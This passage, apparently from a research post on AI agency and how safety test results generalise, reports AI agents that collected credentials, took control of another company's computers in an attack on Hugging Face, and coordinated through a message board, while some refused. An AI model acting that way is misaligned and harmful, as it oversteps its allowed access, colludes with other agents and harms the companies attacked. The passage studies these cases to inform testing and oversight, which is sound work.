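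Sahil's plan depends on a period in which AI systems are very capable but not yet good at seeking power or protecting themselves. He expects one because he thinks real self-protection requires a close connection to one's own physical basis. For example, a person keeps their body at a safe temperature, but a perfect simulation of that person would regulate its simulated temperature while the processor running it overheated. Demski doubts that this would delay self-protection for long, since someone could tell the simulation where it was and it could adjust.

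The attack on Hugging Face is a stronger objection. Some agents sacrificed their own runs for the group, so they hardly seem determined to survive, but they still collected credentials and took control of another company's computers. If dangerous power-seeking doesn't require much self-protection, the safe period Sahil is counting on may be short or already over.

Theorists may also be able to avoid the economist's version of agency without giving up the concept. A reply to *Agency is not a natural kind* argues that agency can be as legitimate a scientific concept as many in biology, and that some accounts of it don't involve maximizing utility. Theorists could use one of those accounts to study the agents along with the network of care around them.

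### When a result carries over to another object

A theorist can reasonably apply a result about one object to another only if the two have a known connection, such as a theorem whose assumptions hold or an experiment that varied the relevant difference.

The theorem of Richens and colleagues, which connects an agent to its world model, applies only to agents that succeed at a wide range of goals. The ExploitGym agents were skilled at hacking but wrong about the scorer. OpenAI shut each agent down after it submitted an answer, so it could not learn from the result. Skill at one kind of task is evidence of accurate beliefs only about the parts of the world that affect success at that task.

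Results about one copy may not hold for many. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a message board. A test of 100 separate agents would reveal this only about 1 per cent of the time, but with 30,000 agents, the chance that at least one starts a board is 95 per cent. Once one does, the other agents are in a situation that nobody tested. Developers can rely on results from single copies if they can keep the copies apart. Otherwise, they need to test the copies together, at something close to the scale they plan to use.

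The group's attack also doesn't prove that every copy would attack, because some agents read the board and refused to take part.

A result about one network with one prompt is similarly limited, but a finding that a system *can* do something applies more readily to other settings than a finding that it won't. A network that breaks into a computer when its safeguards are off has the ability to do so, and developers should worry about any setting that might lead it to use that ability. If the network behaves well with ChatGPT's safeguards, that is little reassurance about how it would behave without them.

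Results about a training process can also go out of date. OpenAI has changed how it trains its models since July, so the rates it measured in the spring aren't a forecast for later models.
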